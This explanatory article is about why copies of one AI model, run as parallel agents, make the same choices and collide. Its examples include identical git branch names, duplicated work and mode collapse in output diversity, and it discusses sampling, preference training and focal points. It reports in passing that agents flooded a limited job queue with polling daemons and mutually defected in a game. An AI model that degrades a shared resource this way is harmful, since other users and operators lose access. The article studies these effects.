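# Collisions among copies of one AI model that compete for the same resources

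## What happens when copies of one model want the same thing?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do much of their work as agents, which are programs in which a model reads instructions, uses software tools and works for hours with little supervision. An organisation that needs more work done can run many agents on one model at once. These copies tend to make the same choice when they face the same situation. This is harmless, and often useful, when the same choice can be right for all of them. It causes problems when only one copy can have what they all choose, or when a choice stops being worthwhile once many agents make it.

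In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a small case of this in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Its researchers started 30 agents at the same time, all running the same model, to build a computer game. Eighteen of them created a git branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Most software developers use a program called Git to keep the history of their code. Each saved snapshot is a commit, and Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* defines a branch as a movable pointer to one of those commits. A developer makes a branch to work on something without disturbing the main line of the project. Any name will do on the developer's own machine, but names can clash when developers send their branches to a shared repository, the central store of the project. Suppose two agents start from the same commit, each make a branch called "mvp-game-loop", and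 add work to it. The first agent's upload succeeds. Git rejects the second because accepting it would discard the commits already there. The second agent can then rename its branch, fetch the first agent's work and merge the two, or force the upload. According to Git's manual, forcing an upload blindly will lose the other person's work.

Anthropic gives the count but doesn't report what happened afterward, so it is unclear how many of the 18 agents lost time or code. In the branch name, "MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", the smallest version that works, and a game loop is the cycle of code that reads the player's input, updates the game world and draws it again. An agent that picks this name has probably decided to write the core of the game first. If so, the 18 agents shared a plan as well as a name, and renaming 17 of the branches would still have left all 18 writing the same code.

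### Copies, contexts and sampling

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A copy is one running instance of the model, and every copy uses the same weights. Two copies can therefore differ only in the input they receive and in the random sampling of their output.

A copy's context is everything it reads before it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far, any files it has opened, and any messages from other agents. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the text a model can refer to while it writes, to working memory. Thirty agents that start together on one prompt begin with nearly the same context. Their contexts become less alike as they open different files and get different replies, which is one reason to expect the worst clashes in the first minutes of a job.

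The luck comes from sampling. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text that for Claude average about 3.5 English characters. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the context for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, although Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs.

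Each copy samples its output at random, but all copies sample from the same probabilities. If the model gives one branch name a high probability, every copy is likely to choose it, and sampling separately helps only when a copy happens to pick a less likely name. An agent also writes out a plan before it acts, which gives random sampling several chances to make two copies diverge, but in the branch experiment 18 agents still chose the same name.

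Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance". Agents differ only in their context, their scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions) and their underlying model. When all three match, agents act very similarly even when the range of possible actions is enormous, so if one makes a mistake, many others will make it too.

### What else the agents did alike

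The same report describes four more cases. In a simulated writers' workshop, agents wrote short fiction and criticised one another's drafts. The researchers gave no guidance on subject matter, yet several agents, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, the researchers asked a swarm of agents to work together while each made something impressive of its own. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which produces images by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates program code, including its own source code, into a form the computer can run. The agents could talk to each other throughout, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

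Another case used the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player a higher reward whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, since a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. Anthropic's agents could also communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, so all their rewards fell.

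The most dramatic numbers come from a job queue in which agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up polling daemons, background programs that repeatedly check whether a job can go in, in this case 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500.

Anthropic offers these examples as illustrations. It gives no count for the story title, the queue figures come from a single run, and no group of people did the same tasks for comparison. Anthropic also expects agents in real-world use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories, and so different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claude. Even under an identical prompt, a swarm of agents searching for software flaws in Anthropic's own work came to specialise in different types of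 flaw. Anthropic still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. That seems a reasonable bet on this evidence, but measurements are needed to establish how large the difference is.

### When sameness does harm

Copies of a model can behave alike without causing harm. The 18 agents' identical branch names caused harm because the agents shared a repository, where a name can point to only one line of work. If they had been working in 18 separate repositories for 18 separate customers, the same names would have hurt nobody, just as developers all over the world can have branches called "test" without conflict.

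*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of one model play each other in a range of simple games. Identical reasoning helped in games where both players gain by making the same choice, since two copies tended to converge on the same option. It hurt in games where the players had to choose differently. With the same information and nothing to break the tie, the copies were more likely to make the same choice than different ones.

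In a strict collision, two or more agents make the same choice when only different choices succeed. The prisoner's dilemma case doesn't quite fit this definition, because the agents would have been much richer if they had all cooperated, and they would have been just as uniform. Forcing agents to choose differently cures a collision, but it would be a poor cure for mutual defection, since it would also rule out mutual cooperation.

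### Names, locks, tasks and strategies

Collisions differ in what the agents are competing for, and the cost differs with it.

Collisions over names are the mildest kind. Branches, files, user accounts and database records often need a name that is unique in the system. When two agents pick the same name, the result is usually just an error message and a retry. The collision is much more harmful if the software allows overwriting, because one agent's work can then vanish without either agent detecting it.

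A lock is a marker that only one process can hold at a time, and programmers use it to protect something that two processes must not change at once, such as a file or a bank balance. When many agents want the lock at the same time, one gets it and the rest wait. If each agent holds one lock while waiting for another's, they can all get stuck. It is worse still when a clash leaves every agent with nothing. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which two agents have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls, and an agent gets a ball only if the other did not reach for it in the same step. Agents with identical prompts, sampling at temperature zero, never collected all eight. After each clash, both revised their choice in the same way and reached for the same ball again.

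Tasks collide when several agents take on a job that needs only one. Nothing breaks, and each agent may do excellent work, but the group repeats the same work while other jobs go undone. This happened in Artificial Wasteland, a web project that instances of Claude build without any shared memory. Five instances took on the same new programme of work at once, which the notes of the project's *The Same Dice* call its classic failure.

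The maintainers of Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most of the world's servers, have seen something similar. Security reports rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in about two years, according to a spring 2026 comment by Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them (reproduced in April by Simon Willison, 2026). Most were correct, but the team now received duplicate reports from different people every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same things with the same tools, as reported in TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. People on the security list were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that a fix already existed. Under the kernel's documentation on *security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with AI help should now treat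 it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

This is weaker evidence about copies than a controlled experiment would provide, because the reporters are separate people and Tarreau allows that their tools may differ slightly. More bug hunters would produce more duplicates even if each used a different tool, but it is harder to explain the same-day timing by numbers alone. The timing suggests that the tools lead people to the same bugs, and maintainers who never chose to run an agent have to deal with the duplicate reports.

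Strategies collide when a plan that works for one agent fails for many. A standard example in economics is the El Farol bar, which is pleasant only when it isn't full. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) explains that customers who all reason the same way will either all turn up or all stay at home. Anthropic's job queue is another example, because asking 30 times a second is a sensible way for one agent to catch a free slot but disastrous when all the agents do it.

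*Agents in Games* (2026), from the startup investor Y Combinator, describes another example. Y Combinator and its partner Olam Labs put 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into one world of the building game Minecraft, with the goal of creating a thriving civilisation. Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down almost all the trees within reach of the starting point. The agent that became their leader soon wrote plans that listed wood as scarce and told the others to explore farther instead of duplicating each other's harvesting nearby. Human players also usually begin by gathering wood, so 50 people might have stripped the same grove. Whatever leads many agents to the same strategy, the resulting shortage affects everyone who uses the resource, including any agent that had planned something different.

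One incident can belong to more than one of these types, as the one involving branch names probably did. In such a case, fixing the label may still leave the task duplicated.

### How often will copies match?

The basic arithmetic is short. Suppose a copy picks option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on. Two copies that draw independently both land on option 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, both on option 2 with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on down the list. The chance that they match on something is the sum:

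match probability = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model chooses among three branch names with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two copies choosing independently will pick the same name 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Most of those matches are on the most likely name. If the three names were equally likely, the copies would match 33% of the time, the lowest rate possible with three names.

Counting matching pairs in an experiment gives an estimate of the same quantity. In the branch case, the first of two randomly chosen agents is one of the 18 that picked the same name with probability 18/30, and the second is one of the remaining 17 with probability 17/29. At least (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35%, of pairs therefore matched. This is a minimum because Anthropic doesn't list the other 12 names. If those names were all different, the figure would be 35%; if they were all the same, it would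 be just over 50%.

People also make matching choices, but less often than copies of one model do. Artificial Wasteland asked 40 fresh instances of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 10, and all 40 said 7. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, all 40 said 37, so the match probability was 100% in both cases. When the polling firm YouGov put a similar question about 1 to 10 to 2,241 British adults, a third of them said seven. Based on the published shares, two of those adults would match about 17% of the time, compared with 10% if they picked at random. Picking an arbitrary number is a weak stand-in for making a decision in a software project, but the comparison provides a human baseline, which the branch experiment lacks.

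The expected number of matches rises quickly with group size, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, so even if each pair had only a 1% chance of matching, about four pairs would match. Three hundred agents form 44,850 pairs, and about 450 would match at the same rate.

Yuan and colleagues state the limits for any number of agents drawing independently from one shared distribution. The chance that all of them agree can be as high as 100%, but the chance that all of them differ is always below 100% and is highest when every option is equally likely. Two agents choosing among eight balls have at most a seven-in-eight chance of picking different ones. For 30 agents choosing among 30 tasks, the chance that each picks a different task is at best about one in 780 billion. Randomness alone therefore can't reliably make copies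 that share a distribution choose differently in a single round.

A perfect split is a harsh standard, and a manager would more likely ask how many of the 30 tasks get done. Suppose the 30 agents choose independently and each is equally likely to pick any task. Any one agent misses a given task with probability 29/30, and all 30 miss it with probability (29/30)³⁰, or about 0.36. Each task therefore has a 64% chance of being taken, so on average the group covers about 19 tasks and leaves 11 undone, even though there are as many agents as tasks.

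In this example, the copies share a favourite task. Each agent picks it with probability 60%, the share that chose "mvp-game-loop", and picks each of the other 29 tasks with probability of about 1.4%. On average, 18 of the 30 agents pick the favourite, and at least one is practically certain to. Each other task has a probability of about 0.66 of being missed by everyone, so the group covers roughly 10 of those 29, or about 11 of the 30 tasks in total. A list that assigned each agent a different task would have covered all 30.

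In these figures, a task counts as covered if at least one agent does it, which suits cases where duplicated work is wasteful but still usable. Where a clash ruins the attempt for everyone involved, the count should include only agents who choose a task nobody else chose. Game theorists call this version the Kolkata restaurant problem. There are as many customers as restaurants, each restaurant can serve one customer, and nobody is fed where two or more turn up. Polenakis and colleagues report that when a large population chooses at random, about 36.8% of customers are served. If 30 agents are each equally likely to choose any task, about 11 succeed. With the 60% favourite, about 8 do.

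All of this assumes that the draws are independent, which is often doubtful for copies. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) argues that a shared random policy is safe for a resource with room for several users, because independent draws make the rate of overload predictable. The paper locates the danger in agents that reason deterministically, and in similar ways, about a shared history. Suppose 30 agents each decide whether to use a server that can handle 20. If each tosses its own coin, about 15 will use it, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 20. If all 30 react to the same log file by the same reasoning, the number may be 0 one hour and 30 the next. Each agent still uses the server half the time, so the two cases would look the same to someone watching a single agent.

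## How similar are the choices of copies, and what makes them similar?

Whether copies collide depends first on how much probability the model assigns to its few most likely options. Researchers can't list the probability of every possible story or plan, so they ask one model the same question many times and compare the answers. Each fresh request works like a new copy with the same context.

### Ten answers, often fewer than three ideas

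*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 questions that each allow many good answers. The team wrote 100 of the questions, including requests for a riddle and for an African capital, and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and counted how many differed in substance. Two answers counted as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names didn't make it a new story. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs made these judgements and agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

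Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models varied more. Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 averaged 6.74, compared with 3.20 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

These counts imply a minimum match rate. If ten answers split evenly into two groups, 20 of the 45 possible pairs (44%) match, and an uneven split produces more matches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 groups, so at least 58% of its pairs matched. For GPT-4o the minimum is 29%.

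Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 hand-written questions, and their answers varied more than those of most of the leading models. The team treats this variety as a low estimate for people in general, because all eight worked or studied at one university. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, the eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. The five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints are Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. GPT-4o's five rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die all fell between 13 and 17, while the people's rolls ran from 7 to 20. When asked about the best car of 2023, GPT-4o answered the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times.

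Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that a user may want consistency in the car case. One person asked the question repeatedly would probably name the same car each time, and answers vary only across a population. Copies of a model are more like that one person than like the population, so an organisation that runs 30 copies to get 30 opinions may get only one.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations and drew 50 answers per model to each question. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of answers a model gave to the same question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity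 exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and question. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

That study has no human comparison, so 0.8 is hard to interpret, but later models score about the same. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

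### Stories

Fiction gives a better human baseline, because so much of it exists. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to reconstruct a writing prompt from each one, and had five models write a story for every prompt. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. The narrator explained the theme outright in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. Subplots were absent from 79% of AI stories and 57% of human ones.

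The team treated those answers as coordinates and found that human stories lay 22% farther from their own centre than a typical model's stories lay from theirs. The human version was the most unusual of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The questions may explain some of the gap between the human and AI groups, because the team asked a model to propose features that would tell the sources apart. It's less obvious that this would make each model's stories look bunched together. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, which is a larger limitation for the question of copies. The study therefore shows that a model's range is narrow across thousands of prompts, but gives little evidence about how similar two copies' stories would be if they received the same prompt.

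Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts and matching human-written stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit writing forum, and had each of ten models write two stories per prompt. A judge then picked which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story. If the source of a story made no difference, a candidate from the same source as the reference would win half the time. The same-source candidate won roughly 80% to 90% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and most of the other models. For human authors it won 30.8%, so a person's story was usually judged closer to a model's story than to another person's.

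An automatic method made these judgements, but it agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of 100. The human figure also depends on which models supply the rival candidate. In a separate run with a different automatic judge, it was 6.8% against the leading models and 50% against a family of small ones. Thennal D K and Hatzel infer that larger models write something close to an average human story. Such stories would be very similar to one another and fairly similar to most people's stories.

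The repetition can extend to small details, such as characters' names. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and she leaves behind a man called Liam. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose these stories to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

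### Peaks learned from text, and what temperature does to them

A model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. If most writers continue a phrase the same way, the model learns to give that continuation a high probability, which is the same in every copy.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each of 750 answers compared time to, and 80.5% involved a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two of those drawn at random would both be rivers about 72% of the time. People have compared time to a river at least since Heraclitus, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the models may be reproducing how people write. People would also give the same answer if asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a".

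Temperature changes how sharply these probabilities peak. The software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example of three branch names with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Temperature | First name | Second name | Third name | Chance that two copies match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
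| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 37% |

At temperature 0.5, for example, squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the first row. Higher temperatures bring the match rate closer to the 33% minimum. The example simplifies by treating a whole name as one option, whereas real software applies the temperature to one token at a time.

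Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less probable than the most probable one. Even so, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

Even at temperature zero, the outputs of deployed systems vary a little, and the usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This usually doesn't affect the output. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can change which one is chosen, and from then on the two copies are working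 from different contexts.

Rounding errors won't stop copies from all choosing a strong favourite, because they can't lift a 30% option above a 60% one. A long plan contains more near-ties than a short answer, so two agents at temperature zero may well word their plans differently, but they may still choose the same branch name. In the ball-collecting test of Yuan and colleagues, agents at temperature zero never varied enough to finish.

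### How preference training sharpens the peaks

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training often follows. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a numerical reward, and the developers adjust the main model to produce answers that score higher. Training for reward alone could make the model drift into strange text that scores well, so the developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original.

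Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both averages are over the answers that the new model produces. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily to penalise it.

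At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales.

Suppose β is 0.1 and raters give the first of the three branch names a reward 0.1 higher than the others. Its probability relative to the other two grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The split moves from 60/30/10 to about 80/15/5, and the match rate rises from 46% to 67%. Doubling the reward gap to 0.2 raises the first name's probability to 92% and the match rate to 85%. A slight preference among raters can thus become a near-certainty in the model when β is small.

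The same formula can also make copies' choices more varied. If the extra 0.1 went to the third and rarest name, the match rate would fall to 38%. So whether preference training makes copies more alike depends on which answers the raters reward.

### Raters' liking for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters tend to reward whatever the original model already found likely. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar and easy to process, and the paper suggests that raters bring this preference to their work. It calls the result typicality bias and models the reward as

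r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y),

leaving aside noise. If α is above zero, a more typical answer earns more reward than an unusual one of the same quality. Putting this reward into the previous formula gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the original probability raised to the power γ. This has the same effect as sampling from the original model at a temperature of 1/γ. If α equaled β, γ would be 2, and the branch names would match 65% of the time, as in the first row of the table, even though the user had set the temperature to 1.

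To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The answer to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigned a higher probability also tended to have the higher rating for helpfulness. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

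This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but weaker evidence about why they do. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer writing may also be more typical, so α may partly reflect real quality. We also can't infer from the estimate how much sharper a given commercial model has become, because that depends on β and the rest of its training.

The paper's own measurements suggest that there is another cause too. It measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The diversity score, which is 100% minus the average similarity, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop therefore came before preference training, when the model was only imitating examples. Some of the variety in a base model's score may be unwanted,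 though. Thennal D K and Hatzel had to leave a base model out of their study because it couldn't write a coherent story.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that related models can lose diversity at different stages of training. One line of models lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and another in preference training. A third, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, kept a median of 94% of its diversity. Rewarding correct answers can also reduce diversity. On grade-school maths problems, one line lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, as probability became concentrated on the dominant correct strategy. But on most other tasks, the reinforcement learning stage made another line more varied.

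Sharpening would also explain why raising the temperature often does little to make copies choose differently. If training has left two options with probabilities of 98% and 2%, two copies match 96% of the time at temperature 1 and still 78% of the time at temperature 2. When Thennal D K and Hatzel raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1, a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning resembled itself 76.9% of the time, down from 99.2%. The versions with preference training barely changed.

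### Asking for several answers at once

If training has made the model favor a few jokes when asked for one, a different request may bring back some variety. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a technique that asks for several jokes, say five, with the probability of each. The most typical response to that request is a varied list rather than the single most typical joke, and the list should look more like the range of jokes the model learned from text.

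Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised diversity scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In the Tulu 3 experiment, the score stayed at around 30% after preference training, about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, while the ordinary prompt kept less than a quarter. Larger commercial models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones.

Asking for a list may increase variety more than asking for probabilities does. Human judges rated the variety of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.83 for single requests to 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, however, the plain list scored almost the same as single requests (2.76 against 2.74), and adding probabilities raised the score to 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list with probabilities did about as well as simply asking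 for all the answers to a question, or slightly worse.

The variety lies within one reply, and 30 copies that receive the same prompt may write much the same list. If each then takes the first item, they collide as before. Something has to draw from the list at random, and a model is poorly suited to this, since all 40 instances in Artificial Wasteland's test picked the number 7.

### Shared context

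Training gives a model its favourites, and copies share them partly because they usually read the same words before they choose. Some of those words are invisible to the user, since chat software wraps every message in a template that marks whose turn it is. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these templates by themselves narrow a model's answers to open-ended requests, even at a high temperature.

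The task prompt also has a strong influence. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) compared pairs of the StoryScope stories written by different models. Two stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer than two stories from different prompts on similar subjects. Some of this is simply because a prompt that specifies a plot will produce stories with that plot. Leaving out the features most closely tied to each prompt hardly changed the figure, but this removed only about two features in 213, so it was a weak test.

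Copies can give less similar answers when each has its own context. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote opening chapters of literary novels. The chapters had an average similarity of 0.682 with one basic prompt and 0.580 with prompts that gave each chapter its own fictional author and biography. The second set of prompts also added instructions about genre, quality and planning, so the drop can't be attributed to the biographies alone.

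The most effective context for varying a model's answers seems to be a record of the answers already given. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models gave answers nearly as varied as those of the eight people. Rephrasing the question or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. The method may work less well for longer pieces. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models write stories in turn, showed each one all the previous stories, and asked for something as different as possible, but the results were still much closer to one another than to human stories. The method also requires each copy to see what the others have chosen, which is impossible when copies start at the same moment.

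### Do the scores depend on the prompts and the measure?

Schaeffer and colleagues object that *Artificial Hivemind* set too low a standard for similarity by comparing answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison would use two answers to one question that express different ideas, such as a metaphor in which time is a river and another in which time is a thief. In the original study's data, they found that such pairs already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

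A score of 0.8 is therefore much less remarkable than a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 makes it look. It still means something, because the original study's pairs passed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. How people would score on the same questions is still unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small crowdsourced pilot, but abandoned it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

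How similar the answers are also depends on the question. *Artificial Hivemind* used metaphors about time as its leading example, and in the re-test, time produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics.

Some models give more varied answers than people do on some tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small models with people by measuring how often two answers matched. On survey questions, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two different people, for three of the four models. On programming problems, where the researchers scored how similar the structure of two solutions was, the models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so at least one was more varied than the human programmers. Further training on enough human answers brought both the more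 uniform and the more varied models closer to the human level. These results suggest that language models are not bound to be uniform, although the largest of the four had only about four billion parameters, and *NoveltyBench* found that small models were more varied than large ones.

The objection weakens the embedding scores more than it weakens the case for collisions, because similar texts can contain different choices, and different texts can contain the same one. Two replies that report die rolls of 14 and 17 are almost identical as text, but two agents that used those numbers as file names would not collide. Two agents can also write quite different plans and still both call their branches "mvp-game-loop". Collisions depend on the share of copies that settle on the most popular option, and that share is high even by the sceptics' count. In the data of Schaeffer and colleagues, the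 most common idea for each metaphor accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that a model could classify. The best rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, reduced this to about 34%. At 48%, at least 23% of pairs of answers match on that one idea, and at 34%, at least 12% do.

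## When does agreeing on the obvious choice help, and when does it hurt?

When copies need to match, it helps that they favour the same option. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a game in which two people who can't communicate each call heads or tails, and both win a prize if their calls match. The prize is the same for two heads as for two tails, so it gives them no reason to prefer either. Players who each tossed a coin would match only half the time, but people do much better because most call heads.

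Schelling called an option like heads a focal point. It stands out to all the players, so each can expect the others to choose it. The reason may be slight and unrelated to the prize, such as coming first in the phrase "heads or tails".

In 1994 Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who had to match a partner. The second group matched more often, so they were doing more than giving the first answer that came to mind. A player can choose what seems likely to come to a partner's mind, or look for an option that a simple rule picks out, such as the number 1 under the rule "smallest". In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran similar tests in Amsterdam and Nottingham with around 50 participants, and added an instruction to guess what a partner would choose.

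### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Researchers score these games with the coordination index, which is the chance that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If n people answer, and m₁ of them choose option 1, m₂ choose option 2 and so on, then

coordination index = [m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

The index was at least 35% for the 30 agents naming branches. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives a normalised score. With five options, random choices score about 1 and complete agreement scores 5. People in Nottingham averaged 1.20 when they simply picked an option and 2.18 when they tried to match a partner.

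Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put the 14 Amsterdam questions and 14 Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. Their main comparison pools seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. When the models were told only to pick an option, their answers matched more often than people's did in both cities. Their lead shrank when they had to guess a partner's choice or coordinate with a partner. They kept up with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

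The models' lead over people in picking requires no skill at coordination. People follow their own differing tastes when they are free to choose, and set them aside when they need to match. One Nottingham question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. Two people would match 29% of the time when picking and 87% of the time when coordinating, because nearly everyone who was trying to coordinate chose money. The models matched 56% of the time when picking and 54% when coordinating, and they most often chose chocolate when told to coordinate.

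Other failures came from cues that few people would use. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who wanted to match chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first on the list. Many models chose 1979 from a list of five years in which it was the only prime number, while the most popular choice among people was 2000.

Aharon and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's open-weight models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. A prompt that placed the model in Nottingham with a local partner raised the models' pooled results to the human level or above. Even with that prompt, the larger model at high effort often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won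 the English football league, instead of 2000.

This test is a poor guide to copies for two reasons. First, it shuffles the options, so models can't reliably match by taking the first one, whereas copies that read the same list in the same order would match every time they did this. Second, it pools seven models, which lowers the score because models from the same family match more often. Aharon and colleagues' figures for three Llama models give a coordinating score of 2.50, above the human 2.18, so people's lead in Nottingham may come largely from mixing models. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that people still came out ahead in Nottingham when models were compared within families.

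### Why a focal point fails players who must differ

Suppose Schelling's players win only if one calls heads and the other calls tails. Game theorists call a game that rewards different choices an anti-coordination game. In theory this game is no harder than the original, since swapping the names of the sides on one player's coin makes the two games equivalent. In practice the focal point now hurts the players. One of them may reason that heads is the obvious call and choose tails instead, but the other can reason the same way, and then both call tails. If they both think one step further, they return to heads.

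If both players use the same fixed rule to get from the description of the game to a choice, they will make the same choice. They can differ only if something distinguishes them, such as a name or a seat number, or if at least one of them chooses at random. A player who chooses at random among n equally likely options will differ from a partner with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. With the 26 letters of the alphabet, the two will differ 96% of the time and match only 4% of the time, so for players who can randomise, differing is much easier than matching.

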